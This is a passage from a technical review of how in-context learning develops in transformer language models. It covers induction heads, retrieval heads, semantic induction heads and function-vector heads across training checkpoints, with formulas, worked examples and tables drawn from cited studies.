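For the wider claim, Olsson and colleagues looked for individual induction heads that do more than copy. They describe three heads from their 40-layer model and report a prefix-matching score and a copying score for each. The copying score measures how much a head's output favours the token it attends to.

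| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 or 26 (the paper gives both) | 0.69 | 0.94 |

When the Harry Potter paragraph is followed by its own first sentences, the literal copying head attends to the earlier copy and predicts the repetition, as expected.

To test translation, the team used a prompt with one sentence in English, French and German. As the model reads a later version, the translation head attends to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next. Because the languages order their words differently, its attention jumps around instead of moving steadily forward. The head does not always raise the probability of the correct translation directly, and the team suspects that later layers process its output further. The low copying score fits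 this explanation, since the head may find the right word in the other language while other components do much of the translating.

In the pattern-matching test, each line of the prompt has two words, a colon and a number from 0 to 3 set by an invented rule. The number is 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. After "January bird:", the model should write 0.

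For "January bird", the head attends mainly to "April fish", a line that has no word in common with it but follows the same rule. Exact matching would not pick out this line. Every label follows a colon, so matching the colon alone doesn't help, and matching the preceding word as well would lead to "grey bird", which has the wrong label, 2. Across a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to the right places. Attention spread evenly over the earlier labels would put about 25% there, if the four kinds of line were equally common.

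These examples make the shared-mechanism claim plausible, but they are weak evidence for how the model usually translates or labels. The model has 1,600 attention heads, and the team picked these three because they behaved in interesting ways, though they report finding many induction heads that can translate. Without ablations, we also can't tell whether the model would translate any worse if it lost the translation head.

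### From exact to approximate matching

Olsson and colleagues propose that a head that copies literally can also use a looser rule, in which A\* B\* followed by A leads to B. Here A\* and B\* only resemble A and B, respectively. Suppose a prompt contains "cold water" and later the German word "kaltes" (cold). The head matches "kaltes" to "cold", attends to "water" and raises the score of words with the same meaning, including "Wasser".

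Olsson and colleagues suggest two ways one head could do both. It might always follow the general rule, with literal copying as the special case where A\* and A are identical. Or it might copy literally when it works on the tokens themselves, and match by meaning when earlier layers have given "cold" and "kaltes" similar representations. They acknowledge that they could not prove from a model's workings that induction heads do this in general.

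*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) provided better evidence by studying Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Its method splits the score for how well a head's query matches a key into a sum of contributions from recognisable features, such as "name of an aunt or uncle".

One prompt mentioned an Aunt Mary Sue and ended with "Aunt Mary". The heads that led the model to continue with "Sue" attended to that token because it followed "Mary" and, independently, because it was part of the name of an aunt or uncle. In a similar prompt about an Aunt Sally, the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

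So the same heads can do both exact and approximate matching, at least in this model and on these prompts. But the experiment did not track the heads through training, so the two kinds of matching could still develop at different times.

**Illustration.** Suppose that a head's match with the right position gets *a* points if the token is identical and *b* points if it has the same meaning. A repeated token gets both, and a translated word gets only *b*. If 50 other positions have a score of zero, the attention on the right position is

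$$\frac{e^{a+b}}{e^{a+b}+50} \text{ for a repeated token, and } \frac{e^{b}}{e^{b}+50} \text{ for a translated word.}$$

| Stage of training | *a* | *b* | Attention, repeated token | Attention, translated word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Late | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

At the early stage, this head would already count as an induction head, but it could not translate. By the late stage, its attention on translated words had risen from almost nothing to 0.75, while its prefix-matching score had risen only from 0.75 to 1.00. A researcher who looked only at the prefix-matching score would date the head to the early stage and miss when it became able to translate.

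### One date for several abilities

Olsson and colleagues track the prefix-matching score, the token-loss difference and the training loss across checkpoints. They do not report when translation or pattern matching begins, and they show both only as examples from the 13-billion-parameter model. Their introduction still describes the heads that form in the window as capable of fairly abstract pattern completion, although the timing evidence is about copying.

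The token-loss difference cannot show when a model learns to translate, because it is an average over all kinds of text, and few texts put a sentence next to its translation. If learning to translate made one in every thousand tokens at position 500 easier by 2 nats, the average would change by only 0.002 nats. The rise in the early window is more than 100 times as large.

An improvement that helps equally at positions 50 and 500 also leaves the token-loss difference unchanged. Olsson and colleagues found that a two-layer model and the 13-billion-weight model end up with about the same difference, even though the larger model predicts better throughout the text. It gains most of that advantage within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues warn that the mechanisms behind a constant score may keep changing, so the case for induction heads is stronger at the time of the jump than at the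 end of training.

The published curves would thus look much the same whether a model learned to translate from the prompt after 3 billion training tokens or after 100 billion. The 2022 results neither show nor rule out a delay between copying and translation. Barez and colleagues point out that a model's behaviour and its internal parts need not change at the same time.

The team's two suggestions about approximate matching imply different times for translation to appear. If induction heads follow the general rule from the start, translation should appear at about the same time as copying, provided the task is otherwise no harder. If they need earlier layers to represent meaning first, translation can appear only after those layers develop, as the composition explanation predicts. Abstractive abilities may not depend on the early jump, since *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) reports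 that they can emerge without an abrupt rise in prefix matching.

### What determines when induction heads form

Aoyama and colleagues turned the date of copying into something researchers can predict before training. Their formula for the number of training tokens at which induction heads start to form is

$$N \approx 574{,}000 \times B^{0.63} \times C^{0.38},$$

where *B* is the number of texts the model processes at each update and *C* is the length of each text in tokens. Predicted and observed dates had a correlation of 0.986, across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights. The Pythia models processed 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens at each update, for which the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens.

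The formula does not fit every training run. The small models of Olsson and colleagues processed about a million tokens per update. For that batch size, the formula gives an onset of less than a billion tokens, but their induction heads formed at one to three billion. The gap may exist partly because the two teams define the onset differently. It may also exist because Olsson and colleagues increased the size of the weight updates gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens.

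Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were recurrences and the same token followed 90% of the time. They did not form when 90% of tokens were recurrences and the same token followed 10% of the time, although repeated pairs were equally common in both cases. Models seem to learn copying when repetition reliably predicts what comes next. Ordinary text contains many reliably repeated names and phrases but much less translation, so a formula that predicts when copying begins may be a poor guide to when translation begins.

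Xu (2026) looked for induction heads in three openly available models with about a billion active weights each, in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*. Xu counted a head if it gave the correct token at least 50 times as much attention as a baseline. Pythia had at least three induction heads at 6 billion training tokens, OLMo at 23 billion, and OLMoE, a relative of OLMo that uses only some of its weights for each token, at 20 billion.

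These dates are upper limits on when the heads formed. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads may have formed much earlier. In OLMo, two of the three heads that pass the test at the end of training already passed it at 10 billion tokens. For Pythia, Xu's main series has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate check found a head with a ratio of 125 at about 2.1 billion. Pythia's strongest induction head had a ratio of 0.2 at 0.5 billion tokens and 3.9 at 1.1 billion, so it began to form at about the time the formula predicts.

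Xu also found that the heads doing the copying change during training. The heads that first passed the test and those that passed it at the end overlapped by only about a third. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads had ratios of 165 and 156, which later fell to 3 and 1. In Pythia, disabling a group of early heads soon after they formed lowered accuracy on a copying test by about 10 percentage points, but disabling the same group at the end of training had no detectable effect. Xu examined only one training run of each model, so the heads that start and stop copying may differ in another run.

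This turnover makes it harder to tell when the abilities in the 2022 examples appeared. The translation head has a prefix-matching score of 0.85, but it may not have formed in the early window. Even if it did, it may have begun to match words across languages much later. Researchers have to test translation itself at successive checkpoints to find out when a model learns to translate from a prompt.

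## Copying nearby text and retrieving text from far back

Induction heads let a model copy nearby text soon after training begins, but the model may not copy reliably from far back until much later. In both cases it has to find the right passage and repeat it, and only the material and the distance change. This is the closest parallel in language models to Piaget's conservation tasks, where children apply the same reasoning to some materials earlier than to others.

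### Retrieval heads

Researchers usually measure long-range copying with the needle-in-a-haystack test. They hide a short sentence, the needle, in a long text on other subjects and ask the model a question that only the needle answers. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this test to find the attention heads that do this copying, which they named retrieval heads.

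As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the position it attends to most lies in the needle and holds the token the model is writing. The head's retrieval score is

$$R = \frac{|G \cap K|}{|K|},$$

where *K* is the set of tokens in the needle and *G* the set of tokens the head gets credit for. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and counted a head as a retrieval head from 0.1 upwards. Between 3% and 6% of the heads in each model passed. When they disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's needle score fell below 50%, while disabling 50 random heads did much less damage.

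An induction head can meet this definition, since a head gets credit whenever it attends to a token in the needle and the model writes that token. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) distinguishes induction heads, which rely on repeated tokens, from retrieval heads, which pick out a passage because a question calls for it. It adds that the two sets of heads need not coincide.

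Many needle tests mix copying and retrieval. Suppose the needle is "The secret passphrase is" followed by a random code, and the question is "What is the secret passphrase?" If the model begins its answer with "The secret passphrase is", an induction head can match those words to the needle and copy the code. If the model has to give the code immediately, the last token is a question mark, and literal matching doesn't lead to the needle.

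Whether the text to be retrieved (the "needle") includes the question affects accuracy even when the distance stays the same. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) compares needles that contain both the question and the answer with needles that contain only the answer. Ordinary transformers retrieved the first kind perfectly at every length they had trained on, but sometimes failed to retrieve the second.

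### Copying improves long after the loss settles

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, tested copying with prompts that contained no questions. They trained models with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens. Each test prompt contained 50 sequences of random tokens, averaging about 18 tokens each, then repeated the first 12 tokens of one sequence. The model had to produce that sequence's last six tokens.

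Simple induction should nearly solve this task. If the test draws uniformly from the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a given token has about a 3% chance of appearing elsewhere in a 900-token prompt, so there is rarely more than one place to match. Yet accuracy stayed low until 10 billion training tokens and jumped at 15 billion, although the training loss had levelled off after 5 billion. The token-loss difference had settled at about 0.5 nats after 1.85 billion. Induction heads should start to form in this set-up at about 0.4 billion, according to the formula of Aoyama and colleagues.

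Lv and colleagues compare the jump to grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training examples. The comparison is loose, since ordinary text contains little that resembles the test and the training loss reflects many other skills. Their measurements of individual heads are more useful. Induction heads formed first in shallow layers and later in deeper ones, so the jump may have come from more induction heads rather than a new kind of component. Lv and colleagues did not test this by disabling the deeper heads.

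Part of the delay comes from the scoring, because the model must get six tokens right in a row. Lv and colleagues also averaged accuracy over sequences from all parts of the prompt, so their results don't show how accuracy varied with distance. At 2 billion training tokens, their models may have copied well from 50 tokens back but poorly from 800, or they may have copied poorly from both distances until 15 billion.

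One result suggests that the late jump doesn't simply follow the formation of induction heads. The jump came after about 38,000 updates whether the team halved or doubled the number of texts per update, so doubling the batch also doubled the number of training tokens needed. For induction heads, Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that doubling the batch multiplies the tokens needed by only about 1.5. If both changes depended on one mechanism developing at one speed, the two factors should be the same. But the two teams used different models and definitions of onset, so this is weak evidence.

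### The rise in 45 OLMo-2 checkpoints

Bayram counted the retrieval heads among OLMo-2-7B's 1,024 attention heads at 45 checkpoints between 84 billion and 3,859 billion training tokens. The count stayed near 100 until about 2,014 billion tokens, then rose about 3.5-fold, to between 300 and 449. The three smaller models that Xu studied had induction heads by 23 billion tokens.

The checkpoints all come from a single training run. Bayram warns that how abrupt the rise is may depend on that run's data, optimizer (the method for updating the weights) or learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the updates are at each stage. The number of retrieval heads was also unstable, and one later checkpoint had only 112.

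The results also depend on the detection method. Bayram's test is quicker than the one Wu and colleagues used, and checks only whether a head attends most to the needle at the position where the answer begins, not whether it copies anything. Of the heads in the released OLMo-2 that were picked by either this test or a stricter copying score, 47% were picked by both. After the rise, about 30% to 44% of all heads passed the quick test, far above the 3% to 6% that Wu and colleagues found in finished models. Many of the new heads may attend to the needle without being important for retrieving it.

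The released model has only 81 to 95 retrieval heads by the same kind of test, and Bayram does not explain the difference. The 45 checkpoints come from the first stage of training, so a later stage may have reversed the rise.

The released model's 87 retrieval heads were enough for it to find the passphrase every time in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. Disabling them reduced accuracy to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect. OLMo-2 already had about 100 retrieval heads at the earliest checkpoint, so it may have been able to retrieve the passphrase by then, but Bayram doesn't report accuracy on this task for the intermediate checkpoints. The number of retrieval heads increased at 2,014 billion tokens, but the ability to retrieve the passphrase could therefore have appeared long before.

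Needle retrieval can still appear well after induction heads do. *Long Context Pre-Training with Lighthouse Attention* (2026) reports that models with 530 million weights scored near zero on the usual prose test after about 50 billion training tokens. The paper therefore uses an easier test, in which the model only had to pick which of ten digits the text contained.

### Training on longer texts strengthens existing heads

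Developers often train a model on short texts first and then on longer ones. This later training seems mostly to strengthen existing heads, though we might expect it to create new ones if long-range retrieval needed its own heads.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, studied Hunyuan-A13B, Tencent's 80-billion-weight model, as they extended its context limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. They ranked its heads by retrieval score at several points over 200 billion tokens of extra training. Of the top 30 heads at the start, 24 were still in the top 30 after 20 billion tokens. Between later checkpoints, 28 or 29 of the 30 stayed the same. Unrelated rankings would share about one head by chance. The number of heads above the 0.1 threshold grew, mainly because existing scores rose.

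In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) found the same in much smaller models, which they trained first on texts of 4,096 tokens and then on texts of 262,144 tokens. They compared three designs with different head widths, meaning the number of entries in each head's query and key vectors.

| Head width | Retrieval heads before | Retrieval heads after | Present both times |
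|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 4.00 |
| 256 | 8.33 | 8.33 | 8.00 |
| 512 | 5.00 | 6.33 | 5.00 |

The counts are averages over three training runs. Tokui and colleagues adjusted the earlier models' attention to handle the long test texts, but did not change the models' weights.

Both studies start from models that had already finished their main training, so they can't show when the retrieval heads first formed. However, their results make it less likely that a model needs a new set of heads each time the distance grows.

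### Distance and distractors

In longer texts, more positions compete for a head's attention. That alone could make long-range copying appear later in training than nearby copying, even if the same head does both.

In the earlier example of a head that learns to match translated words, attention was split between the right position and 50 others. If the right position has a match score of *s* and there are *n* other positions, it gets attention of $e^s/(e^s+n)$, which shrinks as *n* grows.

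| Other positions (*n*) | Attention when *s* = 5 | Score needed for attention of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 5.0 |
| 900 | 0.14 | 7.9 |
| 50,000 | 0.003 | 11.9 |

If *s* grows slowly during training, the head will copy well in short texts much earlier than in long ones, and task demands alone would explain the delay.

Distance and the amount of competing text usually increase together. Liang and colleagues separated them by keeping the amount of text after the needle fixed and adding more before it. The needle was then always equally far from the question. Before the extra training, the model still became less certain of the answer as they added text, and afterwards it was much less affected. Distractors therefore matter apart from distance. (Some of this effect may have a different cause, if the longest prompts exceeded the 32,000 tokens the model could originally handle.)

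### Shared heads or separate ones

The best evidence that copying and retrieval share heads comes from *RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an attempt to save memory. The researchers gave models 2,500 random tokens repeated four times and selected the 14% of heads with the highest induction scores. They added the top 1% of "echo heads", which attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. Only these heads kept full access to the text. The others could attend only to its first few tokens, the most recent 4,000 or more, and an averaged summary of the rest.

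Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a model with 7 billion weights, scored 86.59% on the needle test with some heads restricted, close to its 87.05% with every head unrestricted. When Tang and colleagues kept only the top 5% of induction heads, the score fell to 69.54%. On a question-answering test, giving full access to randomly chosen heads was no better than giving it to none.

So heads identified by how they copy random tokens do most of the long-range retrieval in this model. But the selection includes 15% of all heads, about three times the share that Wu and colleagues count as retrieval heads, so it could include retrieval heads that are only weak induction heads. It also favours heads that can match across 2,500 tokens, which many induction heads may not be able to do.

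In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added a component that points to an earlier position and copies its token, and trained it only through ordinary next-token prediction. It raised needle accuracy from 14.3% to 99.4% in texts of up to 64,000 tokens, in a model whose other heads could attend to only the last 256 tokens. Models with this component also relied on fewer induction heads. One mechanism can evidently learn to copy both nearby and distant text, although ordinary models may not use one mechanism for both.

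Retrieval can also improve through changes outside the heads. Tokui and colleagues repeated the long-text training with the attention weight matrices frozen. Models with the widest heads still gained 7.35 points on a set of long-context tests, so the parts that supply the heads with information must have improved. Training the matrices as well added only another 2.32 points for these models. Models with the narrowest heads gained nothing while the matrices were frozen.

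It seems most likely that literal copying over longer distances develops later because it demands more of largely the same heads. Answering a question about the needle probably requires more than copying, because the model must connect the question to a passage that may share few words with it.

### Overlap during training

A direct test would compare the induction heads with the retrieval heads at every checkpoint. If the heads that joined Bayram's count after 2,014 billion tokens had long had high prefix-matching scores, the rise would reflect existing induction heads retrieving text from further back. If they had never had high scores, the rise would more likely come from separate heads. None of these studies reports that comparison, though some of the necessary data exist. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) tracks the copying scores of selected heads through the training of the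 same model, OLMo-2-7B, and Bayram has released data for each checkpoint.

| Measurement | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and retrieval heads during training | Separate measurements in OLMo-2-7B | Their overlap at each checkpoint |
| Copying accuracy during training | An average over positions, from Lv and colleagues | Accuracy at each distance |
| Needle accuracy in OLMo-2 | The released model, from Bayram | The 45 earlier checkpoints |
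| Effect of disabling retrieval heads | Finished models, from Wu and colleagues and Bayram | The same test during training, and for induction heads |

Both sets of heads in the comparison would have to come from the same checkpoint, since the heads that do the copying change during training. The result would also depend on how a retrieval head is defined. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.1 8B, the top eight heads by its measure include none of the top eight from the needle test. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a score based on literal copying can miss heads that retrieve by meaning. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) reports that the active heads change from token to token, even within one answer.

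Some overlap between induction heads and retrieval heads is expected by chance and would also have to be subtracted. If 100 of 1,024 heads are retrieval heads, about 10% of any group of induction heads would be retrieval heads by chance. If 449 are, the share rises to about 44%, so the overlap could more than quadruple without any change in what the induction heads do.

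## Matching the answer format before choosing the right label

In few-shot labelling, the prompt usually contains both the right label and wrong ones. A model that copies any label from the prompt matches the answer format but often gives the wrong answer. In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained their own model and saved it every 200 steps (updates of the weights) to find when it learned to match the format and when it learned to choose the right label. The model had about a billion weights and 20 layers, each with 16 attention heads. They trained it on SlimPajama, a public collection of mostly web text, using about 4 million tokens per step.

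### Three levels of in-context learning

Ren and colleagues divide in-context learning into three levels. In loss reduction, the model predicts later tokens in a text better than early ones. In format compliance, it gives an answer of the same type as those in the examples, such as a number. In pattern discovery, its answer is correct.

They measured loss reduction by comparing the average loss over the first 50 tokens with the average over 50 later ones. For the other two levels, they invented tasks with pairs of words. A short prompt in their two-class format looks like this:

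```
apple, January: 0
April, orange: 1
plum, March: 0
June, pear:
```

In the two-class task, a fruit followed by a month is labeled 0, and a month followed by a fruit is labeled 1. Any number counts as the correct format, even if it is the wrong label. The four-class task adds pairs of two fruits and pairs of two months, and the nine-class task also adds animals. In the relation tasks, the model should answer "true" for a pair with a certain relation, such as a part and its whole, and "false" for an animal and a month.

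| Ability | Approximate onset (steps) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss reduction | From the start | From the start |
| Correct format, two classes | 400 | 1.6 billion |
| Correct format, four classes | 600 | 2.4 billion |
| Correct format, nine classes | 800 | 3.2 billion |
| Correct labels | 1,000 to 1,400 | 4 to 5.6 billion |
| Correct judgements about relations | 2,000 | 8 billion |

These dates mark when clear progress began. With 20 examples in the prompt, the model gave a number almost every time by step 1,000, but its labels kept improving until about step 10,000. Even the fully trained InternLM2-1.8B made mistakes on the classification tasks after 100 examples.

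### Copying any label is enough for the format

Because the prompt above ends with a colon, an induction head that follows the simple rule makes the earlier labels, 0, 1 and 0, more likely. The model then answers with a number whichever label ranks first, even if it has not compared fruits with months. Ren and colleagues also make this point.

The timing fits, since some heads' copying scores began to rise at step 200, one checkpoint before the two-class format appeared. Copying scores alone don't show when induction heads formed, but the formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives a similar date of about step 250 to 300 if the training texts were 2,048 or 4,096 tokens long.

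The relation tasks fit less well. Copying "true" or "false" after a colon requires the same rule as copying 0 or 1, but the model didn't begin to answer in this format until about step 2,000, and by step 15,000 it did so only 50% to 70% of the time. The scoring may explain some of this, since it accepted any number in the classification tasks but only two words in the relation tasks.

The onset of relation judgements at step 2,000 may also show when the model learned the answer format rather than when it learned to judge relations. An answer must be "true" or "false" to be correct, so a model that could judge the relations at step 1,000 but hadn't yet learned the format would have failed.

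### Why more classes take longer

The ability appears first with two classes, then four, then nine, probably because copying has to be stronger when more labels compete.

**Illustration.** Suppose that induction heads add *S* points in total to the scores of the labels in the prompt, divided equally among *k* labels. A label needs *m* points to overtake the most likely token that isn't a number. The model then gets the format right once

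$$\frac{S}{k} > m.$$

So *S* has to reach 2*m* for two classes, 4*m* for four and 9*m* for nine. If *S* grows during training, the three formats appear in the order Ren and colleagues found, without any new mechanism.

The size of the delay is uncertain. The three onsets fall on consecutive checkpoints, so the true gap between two and four classes could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 400 steps. The gap between two and nine classes must be more than 200 steps, but it comes from a single training run.

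Ren and colleagues also found that the model learned to give correct labels earlier with fewer classes, but this comparison is less fair. A model that copies labels at random is right half the time with two classes, a quarter of the time with four and a ninth of the time with nine, so any fixed accuracy threshold favours the two-class task. The choice of threshold matters in other comparisons too. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that tasks emerge in a similar order across several families of models, with copying early, but only when onset is defined as reaching a fixed level of accuracy.

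The rule is also simpler with two classes, because the first word alone determines the label. If that word is a fruit, the label is 0. With four or nine classes, the model has to use both words.

Repeated words may also help. Twenty examples of fruits and months contain 20 months, so some of the 12 months must repeat. If the query is "plum, January:" and an earlier example ended in "January: 0", a head that matches the last two tokens will copy 0, which is correct. With ten examples per class and months drawn at random, such a match exists for about 58% of the queries that end in a month. This shortcut is less reliable in the four-class task, where either of two labels can follow "January:". Some apparent pattern discovery in the two-class task could be literal copying.

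### Semantic induction heads

Ren and colleagues attribute pattern discovery to another kind of head, which they call a semantic induction head. It attends to one word and raises the probability of a related word from earlier in the text, instead of copying the first. For example, it might attend to "pen" and make "writing" more likely, because a pen is used for writing.

They measure this with a relation index. At a position where the head attends mostly to "pen", they convert its output into a probability for each word that has already appeared. They subtract the average of these probabilities from each one and set negative results to zero. The index is the share of the remaining total that belongs to the related word *o*:

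$$r = \frac{q_o}{\sum_k q_k}, \qquad q_k = \max(0,\; p_k - \bar{p})$$

Suppose the text so far contains four different words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Subtracting the average, 0.25, and replacing negative results with zero leaves 0.25, 0.05, 0 and 0. If "writing" is the word with probability 0.3, its index is 0.05/0.30, or about 0.17. Ren and colleagues average the index over many positions and word pairs. In InternLM2-1.8B, the best heads scored nearly 0.3 for pairs of a subject and its verb, while every head scored below 0.1 when the "related" word was just the tenth token of the text.

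In the model Ren and colleagues trained, some heads' relation indexes rose from the beginning, and others began to rise after about 1,000 or 2,000 steps, roughly when the model began to choose correct labels. Starting at step 1,000, some heads' copying scores fell. Ren and colleagues infer that semantic induction heads are crucial to in-context learning, and suggest that literal copying sometimes leads to wrong answers.

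The change of heads is only weak evidence that a second mechanism takes over, as the composition explanation would predict. As with the timing evidence of Olsson and colleagues, other parts that formed in the same period, perhaps including function-vector heads, could be responsible. Ren and colleagues also chose to plot heads whose index increased, and among 320 heads and several relations, some indices were likely to rise at about the right time anyway. The researchers did not disable any heads to test whether the model then chose the right label less often.

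It is also unclear how these heads would help with the classification tasks. To label "June, pear", the model has to match June with April as the same sort of thing. A head that links a subject to its verb, or a tool to its use, doesn't make that comparison. The relation index also doesn't test for prefix matching.

There is better evidence that copying can interfere with choosing the right answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests OLMo-1B on sentences in which one name appears twice. The researchers replaced the model's internal state at the second mention with its state from a similar sentence without the repetition. After 4 billion training tokens, this slightly improved the model's preference for the right name. In the finished model, the same replacement greatly weakened that preference. The model had evidently learned to use the repetition differently, though this doesn't show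 that the same heads changed what they do.

A model may also keep copying when it shouldn't. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) uses prompts in which every example has the same answer but the new question has a different one. On a letter-counting task of this kind, OLMo3-7B stayed near 0% throughout its main training. OLMo3-32B solved such tasks more often, though not reliably.

### Recognising a task and binding inputs to answers

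The distinction between format and label resembles the one Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) drew in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* between recognising a familiar task and learning new pairings from the examples. They found that only learning new pairings kept improving with larger models and more examples.

Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, used patching to look for two such mechanisms in finished models. A task schema is the kind of task, such as matching names with sports. Binding connects a particular input with its answer, such as Tim with basketball. To transfer a schema, Kim took a late MLP layer's output from a prompt that matched names with foods and inserted it into a prompt that matched names with sports. The model's predictions shifted towards foods in every trial. To transfer a binding, Kim replaced the whole vector at the final position of a prompt where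 Tim played tennis with the vector from a prompt where he played basketball. The model answered "basketball" 62% of the time.

Kim concludes that the two mechanisms are separable, but the experiments used different standards of success. A schema counted as transferred if the probability of food words went up, while a binding counted only if one exact word ranked first. Bindings could therefore fail more often even if a single mechanism did both jobs. Damaging each ability while leaving the other intact would be more convincing.

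Kim's error analysis covers 24 tests of OPT-1.3B, a model with 1.3 billion weights, in which 11 bindings failed. The model gave another example's answer in eight of these failures, and it never gave the answer it would have given without examples in any of the 11. So a fully trained model can still follow the answer format but copy the wrong answer from the prompt.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, came closer to damaging the two abilities separately. They looked for task-recognition heads, which favour the possible labels as a group, and task-learning heads, which favour the right label over the others. Disabling the top 3% of task-recognition heads in Llama3-8B cut the share of answers that were one of the labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the top 3% of task-learning heads reduced that share by only about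 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%. Disabling induction heads had much the same effect as disabling task-recognition heads.

This supports the idea that induction heads mainly supply the format and other heads choose the label. But when Yang and colleagues replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with 0 and 1, disabling the task-recognition heads made little difference. They had selected these heads using the original labels, so other heads may recognize the task when the labels are numbers. Ren and colleagues' tasks used numbers, so the result doesn't directly confirm their account.

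### Checkpoints of openly available models

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked task recognition and task learning through the training of Pythia, OLMo and several other models. One ability often improved while the other got worse, in some models more than half the time. The two didn't develop in a clean sequence, but this doesn't contradict the finding that models match the answer format before they choose the right label. The examples in the recognition test have random labels, so the model has to know the correct answer from training. The study also used 16 evenly spaced checkpoints and the final model. In a model trained on a trillion tokens, the first checkpoint would come long after the 8 billion tokens in which Ren and colleagues saw all their onsets.

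*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) offers a closer test and describes how trained models choose the label. Its prompts pair sentences with invented labels, which might be "foo" for sentences about food and "bar" for praise. In Qwen3-4B, heads in the middle layers mark each label with the class of the sentence before it. Heads in later layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend to labels whose mark matches the class of the new sentence and copy them. This is the induction rule, except that the heads match on "preceded by a sentence about food" instead of "preceded by lamp".

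Disabling 20 readers lowered the model's preference for the right label by 0.74 nats, while disabling 20 random heads hardly changed it. Unlike a head that copies any label after a colon, the readers depend on other heads to compute the class first, so choosing the right label seems to involve composition, at least in fully trained models.

Gao and Gao tested 11 checkpoints of OLMo-2 to see when these abilities appear. In prompts where each label appeared twice, the most likely next token was a label at every checkpoint. The smaller model, which has a billion weights, was first tested after 21 billion training tokens. At that checkpoint, it gave the right label only about 1.1 times as much probability as the wrong one. It matched the answer format but barely favored either label, much like Ren and colleagues' model at step 400.

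In prompts where no label appeared twice, the larger OLMo-2, with 7 billion weights, came to prefer the right label within 630 billion tokens of training. The smaller OLMo-2 never did in 4 trillion tokens. Ren and colleagues' model, similar in size to the smaller OLMo-2, began to choose correct labels after about 5 billion.

The tests differ enough to explain much of this gap. Gao and Gao gave four examples instead of 20, and the model had to classify whole sentences. It is also unusually hard to date an ability using prompts without a repeated label, because some models that can do the task often don't answer these prompts with a label. The finished Qwen3-4B does so on only 10% of them. The date for the larger OLMo-2 is also rough, because it comes from 30 prompts per checkpoint and an accuracy of 67%.

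## Few-shot accuracy, induction heads and function-vector heads

In trained models with more than about a billion weights, few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task shown in the examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that these heads appear much later in training than induction heads, but that accuracy starts to rise when the induction heads form. They also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads. Researchers may therefore have credited few-shot learning to the wrong heads, or induction heads may matter only as a step towards it.

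### How to find a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about the task itself. Suppose the task is to give the opposite of a word. The researchers run the model on many prompts such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", record what one attention head adds at the last token, and average this output over the prompts. Because each prompt asks about a different word, the average can encode what the prompts have in common, including the task, but not a particular answer such as "late".

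Next, they shuffle the answers, so that the prompt reads "hot: short, tall: cold, early:". The words and the layout are the same, but the examples no longer show opposites, and the model is less likely to answer "late". They run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace the head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measure how much the probability of "late" rises:

$$\text{gain} = p(\text{late} \mid \text{average output inserted}) - p(\text{late} \mid \text{shuffled prompt only})$$

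If the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.16, the gain is 0.06. The head's function-vector score is its average gain over many prompts and tasks.

Todd and colleagues computed the function vector for a task by adding up the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, they used ten of the 448 heads. They then added this vector to the model's internal state about a third of the way through its layers, on prompts with either shuffled answers or no examples.

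| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

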